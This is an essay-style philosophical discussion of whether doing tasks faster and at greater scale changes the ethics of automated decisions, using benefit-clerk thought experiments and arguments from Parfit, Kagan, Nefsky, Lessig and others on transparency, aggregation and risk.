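# Does Doing It Faster and at Greater Scale Change the Ethics of What Machines Take Over from People?

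## The question and how to isolate scale from other differences

Computer programs now do a lot of work that people used to do, such as screening job applicants, reading number plates, learning from books and checking benefit claims. Many of these programs are made with machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The activities are mostly old, and people hold fairly settled moral views about them. They accept, for example, that a clerk may refuse a claim that fails the conditions, that a police officer may note down a number plate, and that anyone may read a library book and learn from it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether those views still hold when a machine does the same thing much faster and for far more people.

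### One clerk, a thousand clerks and a program

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office decides 20 files a day and gets 2% of them wrong, and every error is a wrongful refusal. That is 0.4 wrongful refusals a day, or two in a working week. The office then buys a program that decides 20,000 files a day with the same rate and kind of error, so it makes 400 wrongful refusals a day.

To isolate the effect of scale, the fair comparison is between a machine and as many people as it would take to do the same volume of work. For a program that processes 20,000 files a day, that means 1,000 clerks. The program's 400 wrongful refusals a day sound scandalous next to one clerk's two a week, but 1,000 clerks who each make 0.4 errors a day also make 400. If the 1,000 clerks raise the same moral problem as the program, and one clerk does not, the problem comes from volume. If the 1,000 clerks do not raise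 it, the problem comes from another difference that arrives with the machine. The program's errors may all fall on the same sort of claimant, while the clerks' errors fell more or less at random. The program may be so cheap that the office starts checking files it would never have paid a clerk to open. Or nobody may supervise the program the way a senior clerk supervises the juniors.

One more case completes the set, which is the same program in a small office with only 20 files a day.

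| Who decides | Files a day | Errors a day at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One clerk | 20 | 0.4 |
| A thousand clerks | 20,000 | 400 |
| The program in a small office | 20 | 0.4 |
| The program in a large office | 20,000 | 400 |

Some objections to automated decisions already apply in the small office. Susienka, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, argues that a person sentenced to life in prison, or refused a life-saving treatment by an insurer, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake for that particular person. This objection may well be right, but it applies to one file as much as to 20,000, so it is not an objection to scale.

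The comparison between a machine and a thousand clerks also depends on how the clerks work. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue against comparing machine learning to a single human decider, because bureaucracies already handled most hiring, lending and admissions, with written rules, several people in set roles and some chance for the applicant to challenge the outcome. The thousand clerks therefore have a manual, supervisors and an appeals desk. If the manual contains a mistake, all of them will make it on the same kind of file, so shared errors are not unique to machines. But a claimant can tell a clerk about something the form has no box for, while an office that buys a program has to build in that opportunity deliberately or go without it.

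### Throughput, speed and scale

Throughput is the number of cases an activity handles in a given time. Speed is the time one case takes, from input to effect. Scale is the total number of cases or people that one system, rule or operator reaches. One of these can easily change without the others, though people often use the words interchangeably.

In an eight-hour day, one clerk spends 24 minutes on each file. A thousand clerks can match the program's 20,000 files a day, but each file still takes 24 minutes. The thousand-clerks comparison therefore matches throughput but not speed. We can test speed by letting the program decide its 20,000 files but holding every refusal for two weeks before any payment stops. If that delay removes the worry, speed was causing it.

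Scale can stay the same while throughput varies enormously. A clerk who works 250 days a year for 40 years decides 200,000 files and gets 4,000 of them wrong. The program decides as many files, with as many errors, in ten days. Scale also depends on what counts as one system, rule or operator. A thousand clerks in a single ministry share an employer, whose scale equals the program's. If the same clerks were spread over a thousand towns, each with its own rules, total throughput would stay the same, but no office would reach more than 20 people a day.

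*Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026) uses "scale" more broadly, to mean how an activity's costs and benefits relate to its amount. A bare count is more useful for the moral question because it leaves open whether the costs change in kind or only in size as the count rises.

Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, divides the speed of algorithms more finely, into duration (how long a judgment takes), timing (whether it comes before or after the act), frequency (how often it recurs) and lived time (how the process feels to the person being judged). A throughput figure can hide frequency, since a program that makes 20,000 decisions a day might assess 20,000 claimants once each or 1,000 claimants twenty times each. Susser argues that constant assessment differs in kind from occasional assessment, because each small misstep registers at once and people have less time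 to notice it and correct course.

### What "merely" holds fixed

Someone who says that a machine merely does a thing faster and more often implies that accuracy, motive and rule stay the same and only number and rate change. This reasoning uses the method of contrast cases, which involves changing one factor, keeping the others fixed, and seeing whether the moral verdict changes. *A dilemma for reasons additivity* cites a 1988 discussion of the method by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. In a well-known earlier example, from 1975, James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who, wanting the same inheritance, watches the cousin drown by accident and does nothing. Rachels thought the two men equally bad, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

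The method has known weaknesses. The philosopher Scott Hill points out that other matched pairs produce the opposite intuition, that killing is worse, and that at least one of the intuitions must be mistaken. A single pair of cases about benefit clerks calls for the same caution, since a pair about number plates might produce the opposite intuition. Adding up factors one at a time may also mislead, because factors can interact. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant loners. Volume and shared error could combine in a similar way. One clerk with a fixed prejudice does limited damage, and so do a thousand clerks whose mistakes fall at random, but a thousand clerks with the same prejudice could shut one kind of claimant out altogether. It may not be possible to attribute that wrong to either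 factor alone.

Outside an invented example, it is hard to change speed or scale while keeping accuracy, motive and rule the same. To show how accuracy can change, Susser imagines a social media post in which one user calls another a bastard and threatens to kill him. Later posts reveal that the target is a friend who has just lured the sender to a surprise party. A filter that judges the post in the split second before it appears cannot take the later posts into account. Neither could a human moderator who had to decide just as quickly, so speed causes the loss of accuracy here, whether a person or a machine does the judging.

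The rule tends to change as well, and how much depends on what the office automates. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan separate three practices. An agency can translate its written rules into software. It can train a model to imitate its staff's past decisions. Or it can pick an outcome to predict, such as an applicant's later grades, and use a model to learn from data how to weigh the evidence. No clerk may ever have applied a rule learned from data, in which case there is no human version to compare it with. Imitation gives a closer match, but a model can agree with human graders about most essays by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, and it will then misjudge different essays than they would. Even plain translation loses the discretion a clerk could use. In one system for deciding who should get a state-provided carer, an assessor recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee,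 which a clerk would have recognized as absurd.

Motive is probably the hardest difference to hold constant, because it depends partly on cost. At $200 a day each, the thousand clerks would cost the office $200,000 a day, and it might well never hire them. McKenna and Hartzog make a similar point about scraping, the automated copying of web pages. A person could copy the same facts from public pages by hand, but collecting them would take so much time and money that most would never be written down. So without the program, often nobody would do the work. An office that can check everyone for almost nothing may also stop asking whom it has reason to check, and its purpose will then have changed. The thousand clerks are still worth imagining, because whether a person would object to them shows whether the complaint is about the work itself or about what its low cost made possible.

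### What counts as a new moral problem

People who call something a new moral problem often mean a larger amount of an old wrong. Four hundred wrongful refusals a day are far worse than two a week, but each is a familiar kind of wrong. McKenna and Hartzog call this "scale is more". Such a problem can be urgent even when the right course is clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* counts something as a problem for ethics only where it is unclear what the ethical course is, which excludes fraud and murder. By that standard, an increase in plain mistakes is mainly a practical problem for officials and raises few philosophical questions.

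Greater volume can also change a verdict or create a new duty when the principles stay the same. Under the Hand formula, an American test of negligence from 1947, a party that omits a precaution is negligent if the probability of harm times the size of the loss exceeds the burden of the precaution, or P × L > B. Suppose that each wrongful refusal costs a claimant $500, and that an audit team able to catch every error costs $5,000 a day. For one clerk the expected loss is 0.4 × $500, or $200 a day, and by this test the office may do without auditors. At 20,000 files the expected loss is $200,000 a day and the office is plainly at fault. The verdict changes above 500 files a day, which is the work of 25 clerks, so the change doesn't depend on using the program. Greater volume doesn't always change the verdict. If the only available precaution were a second reader at $12 a file, the office would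 spend $12 to prevent an average loss of $10, however many files it had. In this example the duty arises only because the cost of the auditors stays fixed while the harm grows.

McKenna and Hartzog warn that such a flip in the legal answer does not show that the effects differ in kind. They reserve the phrase "scale is different" for effects that emerge only beyond some amount of an activity. A few delivery robots on a pavement are annoying, but enough of them make it unusable. Even then, we can object without a new moral principle, and a thousand couriers with handcarts could block the pavement too.

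The claim that a new principle is needed is much stronger. Supporting it would take a case in which people know the relevant facts, apply existing principles carefully, and still get no answer, or get one they cannot accept on reflection. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, quoted by McKenna and Hartzog, offers a possible case. He suggests that people might feel more impelled to prevent a small harm to one million of a platform's billion users than the same harm to ten users out of ten thousand, although the rate of injury is one in a thousand both times. Part of this needs no new principle, because a million injuries are more than ten. A sharper test compares the platform with 100,000 companies that have ten thousand users each and together also injure a million people. If the single platform still seems worse, the number of victims cannot be the reason, so it must be the size and power of the injurer.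 That leaves open whether existing principles about power already cover the case. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, holds that novelty alone does not justify treating a technology as a separate domain of ethics, which is one position in a dispute that began with computers in the 1980s.

### Three answers

One answer, the parity argument, is that people may use a machine to do what a person may do, provided the two cases are alike in every morally relevant way. In *Technology as uncharted territory*, Mussgnug (2024) similarly argues that the established norms of a field such as mental health care already apply to AI used in it, and that anyone who departs from them must justify doing so.

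Others hold that quantity alone can change whether an act is permissible. An act that is permissible once may be wrong as one of twenty thousand, even if the accuracy, motive and rule stay the same. Anyone who objects to the program for this reason should also object to the thousand clerks.

We can also keep the old principles and still reach new verdicts, because the facts have changed. If the program brings shared errors, very low cost or less supervision, an activity that was acceptable when a clerk did it may violate familiar principles of fairness, privacy or due care when a machine does it. On this view, the objection also applies to the thousand clerks to the extent that their office has those features.

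## The argument that the human verdict carries over to the machine

The parity argument starts from the human practice that a machine replaces. Some American judges have reasoned similarly in comparing training a model to a person's reading and in allowing police to use devices that aid their senses. The argument has five steps when applied to a single benefit claim.

1. If two cases are alike in every morally relevant way, they deserve the same verdict.
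2. How many other cases the office decides is not a morally relevant feature of this one.
3. So volume cannot change the verdict on this case.
4. In every other way that matters morally, the program treats this case as a clerk would.
5. So if a clerk may refuse this claim, the office may use the program to refuse it.

Almost nobody rejects the premise that like cases deserve like verdicts. Anyone who did would have to condemn one refusal and approve another without naming a difference between them. Even Susienka, who thinks the decider must appreciate what is at stake, can accept it. On that view the two cases differ because only the human one has such a decider, so premise 4 fails.

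Premise 2 is hard to reject for most benefit claims, because rejecting it means saying that a refusal becomes worse because the office also decided many other claims. A claimant who meets the conditions and is refused suffers the same wrong whether the office handled 20 files that day or 20,000. The premise fails when claimants compete for limited money. If a hardship fund can pay only 100 grants a month, whether it should pay this applicant depends on who else has applied. But a clerk who ran the fund by hand would face the same problem, so the exception gives no reason to treat machines differently.

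The conclusion also covers only the verdict on a single claim. Running an office that handles 20,000 claims a day is a separate act, and the number of claims is a feature of that act. In the earlier audit-team example, the office acquired a duty to hire auditors once it passed 500 files a day, although no single refusal had become more or less justified. So someone could accept all five steps and still object to how the office operates.

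Most of the published disagreement is about premise 4, and much of it concerns whether people can find out the reasons for a decision.

### The double-standard debate

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics demand more openness from algorithms than from people because they overrate how open people are. They criticize, for example, a British parliamentary committee that wrote in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks, which learn their own way of deciding and are hard to interpret.

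Human decision-makers would struggle to meet that demand. Zerilli and colleagues quote one account that loan officers rely heavily on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant. A review of research on trials found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors to a similar degree, although nearly all of them try to be impartial. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was credible, so that part of the reasoning usually goes unreviewed. Young (2022) describes work by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

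Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms to give the kind of explanations people give each other. To explain why Mary stayed at home on Saturday, we say that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, rather than describing her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behavior by beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". Software can offer something comparable. An insurer's program might show a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night.

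Zerilli and colleagues also answer the objection from scale, which is that a single algorithm can affect millions of people while a human decision-maker usually affects far fewer. They reply that some people have enormous reach too, such as supreme court judges or an official who can deploy the army. If an algorithm does reach more people, they say, that only raises the stakes, and higher stakes call for stricter scrutiny whether a person or a machine decides.

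This reply treats 1,000 clerks and the program alike, but it doesn't show that volume is irrelevant. Zerilli and colleagues in effect concede that a decision-maker with greater reach owes the public more openness. They deny only that being a machine adds to that duty. Someone who wants stricter rules for the program because it decides 20,000 files a day can accept this position, provided they want the same rules for a human office that decides as many.

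Machines may even be easier to examine than people. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, make this case for screening decisions such as hiring. One algorithm, the "trainer", takes past data and an outcome to predict, such as a salesperson's future revenue, and produces a second, the "screener", which scores each new applicant. An investigator who finds that the firm hires fewer women can check which data the trainer used and which outcome it was set to predict. The investigator can also change one detail of an application and rerun the screener to see whether the score changes. This test is needed because reading an algorithm's code generally isn't enough to know what it will do. Nobody can rerun a manager's decision, and the manager may lie about the reasons for it or sincerely not know them.

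Scale makes examination easier, because one examination of the screener covers every file it scores, while 1,000 clerks might need 1,000. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) likewise holds that examining human deciders, through affidavits, testimony and tests for bias, almost certainly costs more than examining a model. But this advantage depends on good records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make firms store the training data and every other component for inspection. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

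Kleinberg and colleagues' argument is in tension with the complaint about a double standard. Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody in the field had argued that algorithms have more potential for transparency than people. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, algorithms do have more potential. That seems to be a reason to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people, since we should make important decisions as open as we reasonably can.

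Some philosophers defend a double standard on roughly these grounds. One of their examples is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 that crashed, killing 189 people. The system that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. An explanation like the one about Mary would be that the system "believed" the plane was climbing, which is true in a way but far less useful than knowing that the design let one faulty sensor have that effect, because engineers can change the design. Nobody can inspect or redesign a pilot's brain to the same extent, and these philosophers think people bear more responsibility for what they can design.

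They add that some neural networks may not have reasons that could be reported. A network that recognizes dogs may combine the values of hundreds of pixels in ways that match no concept people have. Other software can produce an approximate explanation in ordinary words, but it may be hard to tell whether that explanation matches what the network computed. I think these arguments are fairly strong against Zerilli and colleagues, but they would apply equally to a program that decided one case a year.

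Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, denies that the standard is double. Even if algorithms are as transparent as people, he argues, what remains hidden in them may be more dangerous. Human reasoning evolved slowly and works in much the same way from one person to the next, so its hidden prejudices are fairly predictable. Algorithms change fast and differ in their data, design and goals, so they might discriminate in ways that nobody has thought to look for. Hill adds that if there were humans who were just as varied and unpredictable, we should not entrust decisions to them either. He therefore accepts that similar cases should be judged alike, but denies that these cases are similar. Hill gives no figures on how often real systems discriminate in new ways or how often tests like those of Kleinberg and colleagues would catch it, and how widely his argument applies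 depends on both.

### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar dispute about the internet in the 1990s. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996), a federal judge, argued that the internet needed no body of law of its own. He took his title from a dean who was proud that his law school offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Many cases involve people selling horses, racing them or being kicked by them, but a student will understand those cases better by studying the general law of contracts and injuries.

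He applied the same thinking to copying. Computers make copying cheaper, as the printing press did before them. This may tempt more people to break the law, and so justify more spending on prosecution, but, in his words, "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance". That is close to premise 2, because it implies that cheaper copying leads to more copies without changing the status of any one of them.

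Part of Easterbrook's case did not depend on parity. He thought lawyers' beliefs about computers were likely to be false, and he pointed out that courts had not even settled when a researcher may photocopy a journal article. He also wanted some new rules, including property rights in internet domain names, which people were then claiming first come, first served.

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, answered that existing rules often depend on facts about the physical world that no lawmaker wrote down. If a shop guard recorded your name, cameras tracked every item you looked at, and an employee followed you and timed how long you spent in each aisle, you would notice and could leave. An online shop can do all of this without your noticing. A ban on selling pornography to children works in a shop because the seller can see who is a child, but the operator of a website in the 1990s could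 not.

In the shop example, the problem is that customers can't see they are being watched, and the number of customers matters little. Even a single online customer loses the choice to leave, and customers in a physical shop would lose it too if the shop hired people to watch them through peepholes. Lessig's discussion of spam, by contrast, is about cost. When he wrote, a list of ten million email addresses sold for $100, or a thousandth of a cent per address, so a sender could profit even if hardly anyone replied. Lessig suggested applying trespass law to spam, or requiring senders to label it, so that sending it would cost more.

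Easterbrook could reply that trespass is an old principle. The two men would then disagree less than they seem to, since lawmakers can keep an old principle and still need a new rule to apply it, now that high costs no longer help prevent violations. For the parity argument, this means a verdict on a human activity may depend on unstated conditions. It is acceptable for shopkeepers to watch their customers partly because the customers can see them doing it. Anyone who extends that verdict to a machine has to check that the condition still holds.

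### Comparing the program with an office

Defenders of parity may also be comparing machines with the wrong human practice. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider the view that machine learning needs no special concern because people are black boxes too, and often more biased. They call this a strawman because, as noted earlier, machine learning mostly replaces bureaucracies. People expect a bureaucracy to give reasons, treat similar cases alike and hear appeals. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom they quote, writes that institutions require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". If she is right, offices have safeguards because people can hide their motives, so evidence that people do this doesn't justify dropping the safeguards when a program takes over.

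Zerilli and colleagues doubt that the safeguards achieve much. They say that rights of appeal are limited and that groups often accept poor reasons. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone push into a photocopier queue if the person gave a reason, even an empty one such as having to make copies. This is weak evidence about appeals, because a person at a photocopier has much less at stake than a benefits tribunal. Zerilli and colleagues also argue that even if a committee is more transparent than a machine, the comparison is uneven, because a committee is more transparent than a single person too. That is fair, but an office that replaces a committee with a machine would still lose any extra transparency the committee provided.

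The need for these safeguards varies across the three forms of automation described earlier. Turning an office's written rules into software improves consistency, because the software applies the same rule to every file. But programmers may mistranslate the policy, or fill its gaps with choices that no official approved. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over twenty years because of flawed software. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that none of these problems is specific to machine learning. A badly drafted manual could also mislead 1,000 clerks, and claimants would need an appeals desk just as much.

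A model that imitates past human decisions can even out the differences between a strict grader and a lenient one. It can also copy their prejudices, and people may question it less because it looks objective. A new teacher who learned to grade by copying colleagues could pick up the same prejudices, though parents might be more willing to challenge the teacher.

When a model learns from data to predict an outcome, officials have to state which outcome they care about. People who write rules themselves often avoid doing so. Some American housing authorities, for example, put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents and rarely stated their reasons. But officials can choose the wrong outcome. One health-care system wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, but the model it used predicted their costs. Because Black patients had cost less than equally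 ill white patients, the model underestimated how much they would benefit. A committee that ranked patients by their past bills would have made the same mistake. Applying such a rule consistently doesn't make it reasonable, and the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman consider even a consistent rule arbitrary if it has no good basis.

Predictive models also have limited accuracy. Given a child at real risk and one who is not, models of the kind that agencies use to screen reports of child abuse typically rank the child at risk higher about 70% to 80% of the time. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan ask how accurate a model must be before an agency may act on it. We can ask the same about a caseworker's hunches, whose accuracy the agency may never have measured.

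Nearly all of these complaints would apply in an office that handles 20 files a day, so they depend on which human process the program is compared with rather than on scale. A program can be as good as a clerk working alone and still be worse than an office that gives reasons and hears appeals.

Volume matters more once we consider what the safeguards cost. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that offices could often add them to automated systems but are reluctant to, because they reduce the savings. Suppose that 200 claimants appeal each day and each hearing takes one hour of staff time. The office needs 25 people to hear them, at a cost of $5,000 a day if each earns $200. That adds 2.5% to the $200,000 daily wage bill of an office with 1,000 clerks. In an office where a program has replaced the clerks, the same $5,000 could be most of the wage bill, and a manager looking for savings will notice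 it, even though the claimants need the hearings just as much.

Suppose the office does pay for the hearings, gives reasons and applies its rules consistently. A claimant who still objects that the program's inner workings are hidden has to explain why it was acceptable for the clerk's to be hidden. An objection that applies equally to clerks is not a special objection to machines, though it may still be a good one, in which case the claimant should demand more of the clerks as well. Keeping a flawed human practice can also do harm. Kleinberg and colleagues report that New York judges could in principle jail 42% fewer people before trial, with no increase in crime, if they used an algorithm to identify the riskiest defendants.

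## When many permissible acts add up to a wrong

The parity argument does not settle whether it can be wrong to decide 20,000 files a day when each decision is permissible. People who think it can be wrong often say that at some point quantity becomes quality.

### What "quantity becomes quality" can mean

The idea comes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. In *Science of Logic* (1812–1816), he described how a gradual change in amount can produce a sudden change in kind. Water stays liquid as it cools until, at one temperature, it turns to ice. Hegel thought ethics worked the same way, so that frivolous behavior taken far enough becomes crime. In *Anti-Dühring* (1878), Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, treated the idea as a general law of nature and society. One of his examples was Napoleon's remark that two Mamluk horsemen could beat three Frenchmen, while 1,000 Frenchmen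 always beat 1,500 Mamluks. The Mamluks were better riders, but the French fought in disciplined formations.

Ice and cavalry illustrate different things, and the phrase has at least three meanings that matter here. First, a total may cross a threshold. A river can break down a certain amount of sewage, but one more load kills the fish. Second, acts may together have an effect that none has alone. A family turned away by one landlord can try next door, but if every landlord in town turns them away, they have to leave. Third, the acts may stay the same while the conditions that made them acceptable change. Picking a few wild flowers in a wood is acceptable only while so few people visit that the flowers grow back.

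Anyone who says that a difference in amount becomes a difference in kind when a program takes over should be able to name the threshold, the combined effect or the lost condition responsible, because saying that the program does a lot doesn't explain the change.

### Harms too small to notice

Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells a story that the philosopher Jonathan Glover published in 1975. A hundred bandits raid a village where 100 people are having lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's meal. The next week they have qualms about doing it again. Then they realize that each lunch consists of 100 baked beans, and that one bean more or less makes no noticeable difference to anyone's pleasure. So each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers lose their whole lunch again, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from any one of them.

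Each bandit still eats 100 beans, which is one whole lunch. Glover concluded that we should count a small contribution as a fraction of the harm it helps to cause, not as zero. He called this rule the Principle of Divisibility, according to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for a Pomona College ethics course. The rule gives the right answer about the bandits, but equal shares can mislead. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines five people who together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each rescuer gets an equal share of the credit, each counts as saving five lives, so the fifth should stay rather than go and save someone else, even though staying saves no additional lives.

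*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives a grimmer example. In what Parfit called the Bad Old Days, each of 1,000 torturers has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine 1,000 times. The victim can't feel the difference that any single turn makes, but ends up in severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all 1,000 machines. The victims suffer just as much, but now no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

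Parfit thought that each of these "Harmless Torturers" acts as wrongly as before, and he offered two explanations. Pain may get worse by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer still causes a great deal of suffering, spread over 1,000 people. Or each may act wrongly because he belongs to a group that together causes severe pain. Parfit preferred to rely on the second explanation because of a case in which a single torturer adds one unnoticeable increment of pain to each victim, when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. He was inclined to think that even this man acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed, and under the second explanation they could still condemn the torturers who act together.

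Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, objects that this leaves unclear who belongs to the group. A torturer could say that his turn of the switch made no difference, so he isn't one of the people who caused the pain. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whom she discusses, would count everyone who intends to do their part in a joint project. That includes the torturers, and presumably the clerks in one ministry, but not drivers who happen to pollute the same air. Nefsky also doubts that taking part is enough to make someone's act wrong. In one of Kutz's examples, your friend ruins a flower bed with the picnic blanket while you fetch the drinks. You may owe the gardener an apology, even though you did nothing wrong.

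Much of this dispute no longer applies when one operator performs all the acts. An office that runs a program, like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, produces all the small effects itself, so nobody has to work out who else belongs to the group.

*Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (Maner, 1996) argues that computers raise ethical issues of their own. In one of its examples, a programmer at a bank writes a program that moves half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts into his own. He collects $6,000 a year, while each customer loses six cents. Maner finds this an odd kind of stealing, because no customer loses anything they have a significant interest in.

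The missing beans add up on each villager's plate until there is no lunch left, but no bank customer ever loses more than six cents a year. To find a serious harm to the customers, we have to add losses across 100,000 people. Yet taking even half a cent without permission is already theft. The total makes the theft more serious, but the case can't show that permissible acts add up to a wrong, because each act was wrong to begin with.

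### Whether a single act makes a difference

The torturers' excuse is that no single act makes a difference, and Kagan thinks it always fails in cases like theirs. A butcher might order chickens in crates of 25, so that most purchases have no effect on the orders. But if the day's sales come to an exact multiple of 25, one sale fewer would have meant one crate fewer. A customer who doesn't know the day's total therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered each bird separately. If a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than a customer gains by eating it, the expected harm of buying one is greater than the benefit.

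Pain seems harder to fit into this pattern, because the torturers' switches don't trigger anything as definite as an order for a crate. Kagan replies by imagining that we ask a victim "are you in pain?" at each setting of the machine. The victim says no when no switches are on and yes when 1,000 are. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it, the answer could never change. So at least one setting must feel different from the one before, if only slightly. The victim might report mild discomfort 11 times out of 100 instead of 10. Any torturer may therefore be the one who makes that difference, and has to take the risk into account.

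Nefsky answered Kagan in a 2011 paper, which *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) quotes at length. She argues that a village may overfish its lake even if there is no exact number of fish at which the population loses its ability to recover. She also imagines a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time, and somewhere near one kilovolt the reading jumps from 0 to 1. A random fluctuation in the machine probably explains why the reading jumped then, so we can't say that the last tiny increase made the difference.

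*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* replies that "healthy" is a vague word but the fish still have a definite number of offspring. Whatever the fluctuation was, some voltage was just high enough to move the meter's reading, and one step less would not have moved it. An earlier increase may have made the difference even if the last one did not. This seems right about the meter, but it may not rescue Kagan's argument about pain. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, finds that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case, though perhaps one nobody can perceive. If only perceptible differences matter morally, someone could cross that threshold without doing any harm that counts.

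Nefsky also has an objection that allows for thresholds. *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* compares Ms. Lavish, who drives a large car for fun most Sundays and often flies away for the weekend, with Ms. Green, who occasionally drives her old car to the woods to hike. Suppose one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions. The chance that either drive tips the climate past some threshold is tiny. If that chance is too small to outweigh the pleasure of the drive, Lavish does nothing wrong on any Sunday, but if it is large enough to make Lavish's drive wrong, Green's is wrong too. Nefsky finds both results implausible.

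Her objection is a strong one against judging drivers one trip at a time. It matters less for an office with a program, because the office sets up the program once instead of deciding separately whether to process each file. That one choice covers a year's worth of decisions, which together plainly make a difference.

### Small risks taken many times

Some acts are almost always harmless but occasionally disastrous. Suppose one benefit decision in a million leads to a claimant's death, perhaps because someone who needed the money for heating didn't get it. Call this chance p. The chance that a single decision doesn't lead to a death is 1 − p. If the decisions are independent, the chance that none of N decisions leads to a death is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one death is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

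At the rates used earlier, one clerk decides 5,000 files in a working year of 250 days, and the program decides 5,000,000.

| Files decided | Time for one clerk | Time for the program, or for 1,000 clerks | Chance of at least one death | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 1 year | a quarter of a day | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 200,000 | 40 years | 10 days | 18% | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 years | 50 days | 63% | 1 |
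| 5,000,000 | 1,000 years | 250 days | 99.3% | 5 |

A clerk could spend a whole career on these files and probably never cause a death, while the program will almost certainly cause one within a year. After that, the chance of at least one death can hardly rise, but the expected number of deaths, N × p, keeps growing with every file. If one fault affects many files, the decisions are not independent, so deaths will tend to cluster and the formula for the chance of at least one death no longer holds.

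Parfit made the same point about nuclear engineers. It may be silly to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But suppose engineers ignored all risks that small. If there were many reactors with many components, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance every day of causing a catastrophe, it would not take many days to run that risk a million times.

This arithmetic is awkward for contractualists, who hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles no one could reasonably reject. They usually compare people's complaints one by one, without adding them up, and the strength of a complaint about risk depends on whether we consider it before or after the outcome is known. Before the program runs, each claimant gets a quicker decision in return for a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is a smaller risk than most drivers accept over a year on the road. Afterwards,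 one claimant is dead and the others got their money a few days sooner. No one's few days can compare with a death, so the program then looks indefensible. An office that expects to decide five million files knows in advance that at least one claimant will almost certainly die as a result, though not which one.

The legal scholar Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2012) that contractualists have no good way to decide which risky acts to allow. If they side with whoever is killed, they must forbid most of ordinary life, since driving and building both kill somebody if enough people do them. She thinks most of the principles that avoid this result turn out to add up harms and benefits under another name.

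The philosopher Johann Frick defends judging risks beforehand in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. One vaccine is certain to save every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick thinks we may choose the riskier vaccine because it offers every child better prospects, although about 1,000 children will die. If we judge the choice afterwards, each of those 1,000 has a far stronger complaint than a child with a limp would have had.

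Frick doesn't think that good odds at the start excuse whatever follows. People might all improve their prospects by agreeing to a lottery that picks one of them for a lethal medical experiment. But once someone was picked, the researchers would have to justify the experiment to that person, and they could not. Similarly, an office could be entitled to impose a very small risk on every claimant without being entitled to go ahead with a refusal once it learns which claimant the refusal will kill.

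Neither way of judging fits the common view that five deaths are worse than one. If we judge beforehand, volume makes no difference, because each claimant's risk is one in a million whether the office decides 20 files or five million. If we judge afterwards, volume matters only until one death is nearly certain, because a second victim's complaint is no stronger than the first's. A contractualist who thinks an office should worry more about five deaths than about one therefore needs another way to take the number of deaths into account.

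### Two objections to adding up

If volume can turn a permissible practice into a wrong one, someone may ask which file makes the difference. Any answer, such as the 7,312th, looks absurd. This is a version of the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains with grains of wheat. One grain doesn't make a heap, and adding one never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems to follow that no number of grains makes a heap. By the same reasoning, if processing one file is fine and adding one more never makes the practice wrong, then processing 20,000 files is fine.

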